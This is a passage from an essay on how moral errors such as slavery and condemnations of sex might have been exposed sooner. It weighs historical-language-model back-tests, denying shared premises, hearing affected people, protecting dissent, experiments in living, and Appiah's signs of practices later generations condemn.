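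Testing the model on principles already rejected by 1748 would show whether it can do the task at all. One such principle could be that courts may decide guilt by ordeal, since the objections to ordeals were centuries old by then. Another check would be to test a modern twin, a model with the same design but trained on text from the web. Levine and colleagues trained one for talkie, and anyone can download it from talkie's page on Hugging Face. If a twin of the 1748 model cannot find the fault in slavery either, the old model's failure is weak evidence about the assumptions of its time.

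Grading would be difficult. Underwood and colleagues asked experts whether answers were plausible for 1914. After practice, the experts agreed 79 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. They had to decide, for example, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough". Graders of a back-test would have an easier question because they would only compare an answer with a written standard, but they could not rely on how the answer sounded to detect whether a modern idea had leaked in.

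### What each result would show

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The model questions the premise without having read Gregory or Bodin, and seldom objects to accepted principles | An AI search could have exposed the fault before Montesquieu did |
| It questions the premise only if it has read them | A search could have revived an objection that readers had ignored, but might not have found a new one |
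| It describes the guilty invader but judges that his captor may enslave him | The fault lay in the judging, so generating more cases would not have helped |
| It describes only innocent captives | It looks for counterexamples in the same places as the critics of its time |
| It objects to accepted principles just as often | Its objections are poor evidence against anything |
| It finds nothing wrong with trial by ordeal, or its modern twin cannot fault slavery | The model is too weak for the test to show anything |

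The last result is currently the most likely, because there is so little text to train on. Qiu and colleagues' main source of early English print contains about 60,000 books, or roughly 7 billion characters (around 2 billion tokens). That is less than 1 per cent of talkie's training data. Adding Latin, French and Spanish books would help, and the test would need them anyway, since many of the jurists who argued about slavery wrote in Latin. But software often makes mistakes when transcribing old print. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw software transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

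If researchers overcame this, they could begin to estimate b, the chance that a shared blind spot hides a false principle's fault from every critic. Running the same model a thousand times on slavery would still give only one result, so they would need other rejected principles, each with its own cut-off. Suppose they found ten, and the search missed the fault in one of them however many cases it generated. They would estimate b at 0.1, and surviving scrutiny would then raise our confidence in a principle from 0.5 to as much as 0.91. But with only ten principles, the 95 per cent confidence interval for b runs from almost zero to about 0.45, and at 0.45 our confidence could not rise above 0.69. The estimate would apply to present-day models only if they miss faults about as often as the historical ones did. The ten principles would also probably be famous failures, which would introduce selection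 effects.

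## Which kinds of testing would have exposed the errors sooner?

Adding critics or cases does little when every critic shares the same blind spot. To lower b, the chance that such a blind spot protects a false principle, people have to test the principle differently. They could list the premises both sides accept and deny them one at a time. They could also listen to people outside their own group, protect dissenters, and try alternatives in practice.

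### Denying shared premises one at a time

A critic who wants to try this writes an argument out in full, marks the premises that both sides accept, and supposes that one of them is false while keeping the rest. If the conclusion no longer follows, the critic asks what reason anyone has given for that premise. Aquinas's argument from the purpose of the sexual organs relies on at least four premises that his readers seldom questioned:

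- **The human race needs semen, so it is not surplus like sweat.** Medieval doctors who followed the Greek physician Galen thought that a man who retained too much semen could fall ill. If so, some of it may be surplus after all, and masturbation need not waste anything the race needs.
- **Sex has no other end that could justify it.** Aquinas himself wrote that intercourse creates a kind of companionship even among animals. If companionship is also an end of sex, a couple using contraception still achieve it. To condemn them, a theologian needs the further premise that nobody may pursue one end while blocking the other, which Paul VI supplied in 1968.
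- **Using an organ against its end is wrong even if it does no harm.** Without this premise, the argument has to identify some harm, and it is hard to find one in a single act of masturbation.
- **What matters is the kind of act.** If we judged each act by its own prospects, sterile couples would sin whenever they had sex. If we judged the marriage as a whole, as most of the papal commission later wanted, contraception could be permissible.

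The premise about misusing organs is the most vulnerable. Someone could reject it and keep nearly everything else Aquinas believed about the body, including that eyes are for seeing, but the conclusion would no longer follow. A student in Paris in 1300 could have worked this out without any new facts. He probably wouldn't have changed many minds, because his teachers also thought scripture condemned these acts. But he would have shown them a gap in the argument from reason more than six centuries before the commission's minority admitted that they had no clear and convincing argument of that kind.

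Denying each premise in turn would also have picked out the premise that someone who may kill a captive may enslave him. But denying premises one at a time can fail when a conclusion has several supports. After Montesquieu refuted the captor's right, defenders of slavery could still appeal to race and scripture. A careful critic would therefore deny premises in combination. This soon becomes laborious, since an argument with twelve premises has 66 pairs, but an AI model could write the best case for denying all 66 in a few minutes.

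People can't list premises they haven't noticed, but checking whether their conclusions follow from the premises they did list will reveal some of the missing ones. For example, Aquinas's premises about semen don't cover sex between two women, so he must be assuming something else when he condemns it. This check won't reveal assumptions about which questions to ask, such as that a theory of slavery should start from what the captor is allowed to do.

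A current model has an advantage in finding unstated premises because its training data includes writing from traditions that argued about things Europeans took for granted. Jain and Buddhist writers disputed when killing animals was wrong, so they stated premises that a European theologian might never have written down. But Kierans and colleagues found that models are still mediocre at supplying the missing parts of moral arguments, even famous ones.

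### Hearing the people who bear the cost

In her interview with Examining Ethics, Elizabeth Anderson says that philosophers are a tiny and unrepresentative part of society, so they are badly placed to know what rules other people can accept. She also distrusts their habit of testing principles on imagined cases. People often regret real decisions they thought about carefully, and she thinks judgements about situations nobody expects to face deserve even less trust. This is a serious criticism of using AI to search for counterexamples, because such a search could consist entirely of these judgements.

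Outside critics would have helped most with slavery. Molina relied on what traders in Lisbon told him, although the city had thousands of slaves who could have described how they came to be there. Their accounts would have made it much harder for buyers to claim good faith. The slaves might also have challenged the principle itself, for instance by asking why someone should be bound for life by a promise to serve that he made while his captor was threatening to kill him.

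But meeting the victims is not enough. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells Anderson's example of John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later became a priest and wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was devout and saw what his captives suffered, but he did not have to answer their protests, and he had no scruples about the trade until later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it.

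Animals cannot argue, but researchers can measure how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest, which is evidence of how much she wants it. Better evidence of what animals feel would not have answered Augustine, because he accepted that their cries showed pain but denied that their pain created any obligation. A human would have had to argue against that premise.

People burdened by a principle may also believe it. Many freed slaves in Rome bought slaves of their own, and in 1889 more than a hundred prominent British women signed an appeal against giving women the vote. Anyone who had consulted only these people would have found little reason to doubt that slavery was acceptable or that women should not vote.

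If one AI model plays a captive, her daughter and a foreign jurist in turn, the characters will tend to make the same mistakes because the same training shapes every role. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, twenty such characters would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent critics.

The model may also know very little about the people it plays. Gabriel (2023) writes in the *Introduction* to *Jubilee's Experiment*, a history of how Americans argued about British emancipation, that the archives contain few direct statements by freed slaves. The colonial newspapers mostly give the views of officials and planters, so he often has to infer freed people's hopes from their actions. A model that learned from these records and then played a freed slave would draw largely on what slave-owners wrote. AI systems would be more useful for interviewing and translating for large numbers of the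 people a rule affects, who can say things no model has read.

### Protecting dissent

Protecting dissent would have helped mainly with the principle about sex. If Bentham could have published his 1785 essay without risking his reputation, readers would have had it almost two centuries sooner, though they might still have rejected it. France stopped punishing sodomy in 1791, but in 1960 its parliament classed homosexuality as a social scourge, along with alcoholism and tuberculosis.

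Some critics of slavery also needed protection. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives set aside antislavery petitions without discussing them. Gabriel mentions that Willis Hodges, a Black minister in New York, signed an 1841 petition against attempts to impede the debate. The House's rule seems to have backfired, because abolitionists could tell white Northerners that slavery now threatened their own right to petition.

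But Bodin and Poulain published their objections and few people responded, so critics also need someone who has to reply. The Catholic Church created such an arrangement for choosing saints in 1587. An official known as the devil's advocate had to argue against each candidate, and the candidate's supporters had to answer him. He could dispute whether a candidate met the Church's standard, but disputing the standard itself was not part of his job. If Spain had appointed an advocate against slavery on the same terms, he would probably have spent his time arguing about whether particular wars were just.

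A developer could protect an AI critic by running it where it cannot act on its conclusions and by not training it to avoid unpopular ones. The developer could then publish each objection with a reply. But a model that can easily object to anything could make an argument as good as Bentham's hard to find among thousands of bad ones, and whoever sorted them would bring their own assumptions.

### Free labour as an experiment

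Anderson's preferred method comes from the American philosopher John Dewey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that Dewey treated a value judgement as a prediction that people will value the results of acting in a certain way. Argument can make the prediction plausible, but people have to act on it to find out whether it is true. Anderson applies this to whole societies, which can try new rules in what she calls experiments in living. She thinks these experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected helps design them and interpret the results.

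Her main examples are societies that replaced slavery with free labour. Before they did, it was hard to show that the change would work. A Gresham College lecture compares running an eighteenth-century sugar plantation without slaves to running a modern economy without oil, which many idealists want to do but nobody has yet managed.

When the Colonial Secretary, Edward Stanley, introduced the plan to abolish slavery in the British colonies in 1833, he called it a "mighty experiment". It affected about 800,000 people, and Americans on both sides of their own dispute over slavery watched the result. According to Gabriel, American abolitionists asked whether the former slaves worked harder as free people, and whether their morals, education and religion improved. Their opponents declared that emancipation had brought ruin and disorder. The former slaves had their own aims. They went on strike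 for fair contracts, left plantations, and resisted missionaries who tried to control how they lived and worshipped.

After full freedom came in 1838, Jamaica's sugar crop fell by roughly half. Planters thought this showed that Black people would not work without compulsion. But many of the former slaves had left the plantations to grow food on their own land, which was much of what they had wanted from freedom. The smaller crop was a failure only if the purpose of their labour was to produce sugar for planters. Abolitionists who had promised that free workers would produce more had accepted the planters' measure of success, so they had trouble explaining the result.

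A similar disagreement arose on the Sea Islands of South Carolina, which Union forces captured in 1861. The planters fled, and Northerners tried to show that the former slaves would grow cotton for wages. *Port Royal Experiment*, an encyclopedia article, describes how a manager named Philbrick stocked plantation stores with fine goods to make the workers want cash. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Port Royal Experiment* adds that freed people unhappy with their wages tried striking and bargaining.

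Many of the islands' freed people wanted to work for themselves. In January 1865 General Sherman awarded them the unclaimed land, but President Andrew Johnson soon let planters take back whatever investors had not bought. Early the next year soldiers evicted people who refused to sign leases with white owners. The encyclopedia article calls the experiment a failure for Black uplift. But the freed people had chosen to try working for themselves, and the government stopped that trial before anyone could see the result.

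Anderson argues that in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, freed people's participation produced more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them because of moral argument alone. Events in Jamaica support her argument. Parliament had planned to keep field workers in apprenticeship until 1840, but the apprenticeship ended two years early after protests in the colonies and in Britain.

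Evidence from the American South supports her less clearly. Kirkus Reviews, summarising a 1983 book by the historian Eric Foner, describes sharecropping as the outcome of a struggle between freed people and planters. Under sharecropping, a family farmed a plot in return for part of the crop. This gave Black farmers some independence but left many of them in debt.

In *Unsocial Sociability*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer argues that people almost never design workable institutions, which mostly evolve in small steps, and that leaving this process alone is often the best way to promote moral progress. Sharecropping fits his account because nobody designed it, but it also shows the risk of his advice, because the planters owned the land and had more say in how the system evolved. Parliament, by contrast, ended slavery by passing a law.

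Trials of free labour could provide a much better test of whether slavery was necessary than of whether it was just. Even if every plantation in Jamaica had gone bankrupt after emancipation, owning people would still have been wrong. Anderson could reply that the results also include whether people can accept living under the new rules, and the freed people of Jamaica did not ask to be slaves again. That reply depends on her view that moral rules are rules everyone can accept.

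Experiments would have helped women too. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, the year Mill complained that nobody had tried equality between the sexes. Experiments are less likely to settle the dispute about gay sex, because Finnis and George do not accept a gay couple's happiness as evidence that the couple are really united.

Researchers can have AI models play the citizens of an imagined town and see how they respond to a new law. But this only imagines the consequences, which Anderson thinks people do badly. In 1833 such a model's predictions about freed slaves would have come largely from planters, who expected idleness and revolt. AI systems could be more useful before a real trial, for surveying everyone involved about what they would count as a failure. A planter might have named a fall in the sugar crop, and a field worker a lack of time for her own garden. If someone had published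 both answers in 1834, readers would have known in advance that the two sides were measuring different things.

### Appiah's three signs

In September 2010 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah suggested a quicker test in *The Washington Post*. As quoted in First Things' *Moral Blind Spots*, he gives three signs that later generations will condemn a practice:

1. People have already heard the arguments against it.
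2. Its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity, and offer no moral counterargument.
3. Its supporters avoid facts that might force them to face the evils they are complicit in, which Appiah calls "strategic ignorance".

The signs fit the British slave trade in 1788 well. Bodin and Montesquieu had already argued against slavery, and the merchants mostly answered by appealing to commerce. As an example of strategic ignorance, Patheos' *Today's moral blind spots* quotes Appiah on the people who used the sugar and cotton that slaves grew. In 1788 abolitionists began printing a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, with rows of people packed side by side, which made such ignorance harder to keep up.

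Defenders of slavery in South Carolina in 1850 had plenty of moral arguments. Thornwell preached that God permitted it, and other writers claimed that slaves lived better than Northern factory workers. Anyone who took a lack of moral counterarguments as a sign that later generations would condemn a practice would have concluded that they were less likely to condemn slavery there than in Britain, where its defenders talked about money.

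The signs can also raise a false alarm. Around 1910, Americans had heard the case against alcohol for generations. Drinkers could say that people had always drunk and always would, brewers pointed to jobs and taxes, and many customers preferred not to think about drunkards' families. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 but repealed the ban in 1933, and most Americans today see nothing wrong with moderate drinking.

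First Things contrasts Prohibition with slavery and argues that Appiah missed the main feature of past atrocities, which is that people denied the value of some group of human beings. This test separates the two cases, but it excludes animals. It also gives little help when people disagree about who belongs in the group, as they do about foetuses.

Appiah himself listed prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and the environment. *What will future generations condemn us for?* (2010) quotes his remark that people who eat factory-farmed bacon or chicken rarely offer a moral justification. That is probably true of most shoppers, though some contractualist philosophers do offer one. His signs cannot identify a wrong that nobody has yet argued against, and Williams thinks no precaution can guard against wrongs of that kind.

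To find out how often the signs mislead, researchers could list the practices that people argued about in Britain in 1800 and check which showed all three signs. A historical language model could help classify the arguments, which should be easier than finding a flaw in them. Bull-baiting would count as a success if it showed the signs, since Parliament banned it in 1835 and hardly anyone wants it back, while Sunday trading would count as a false alarm.
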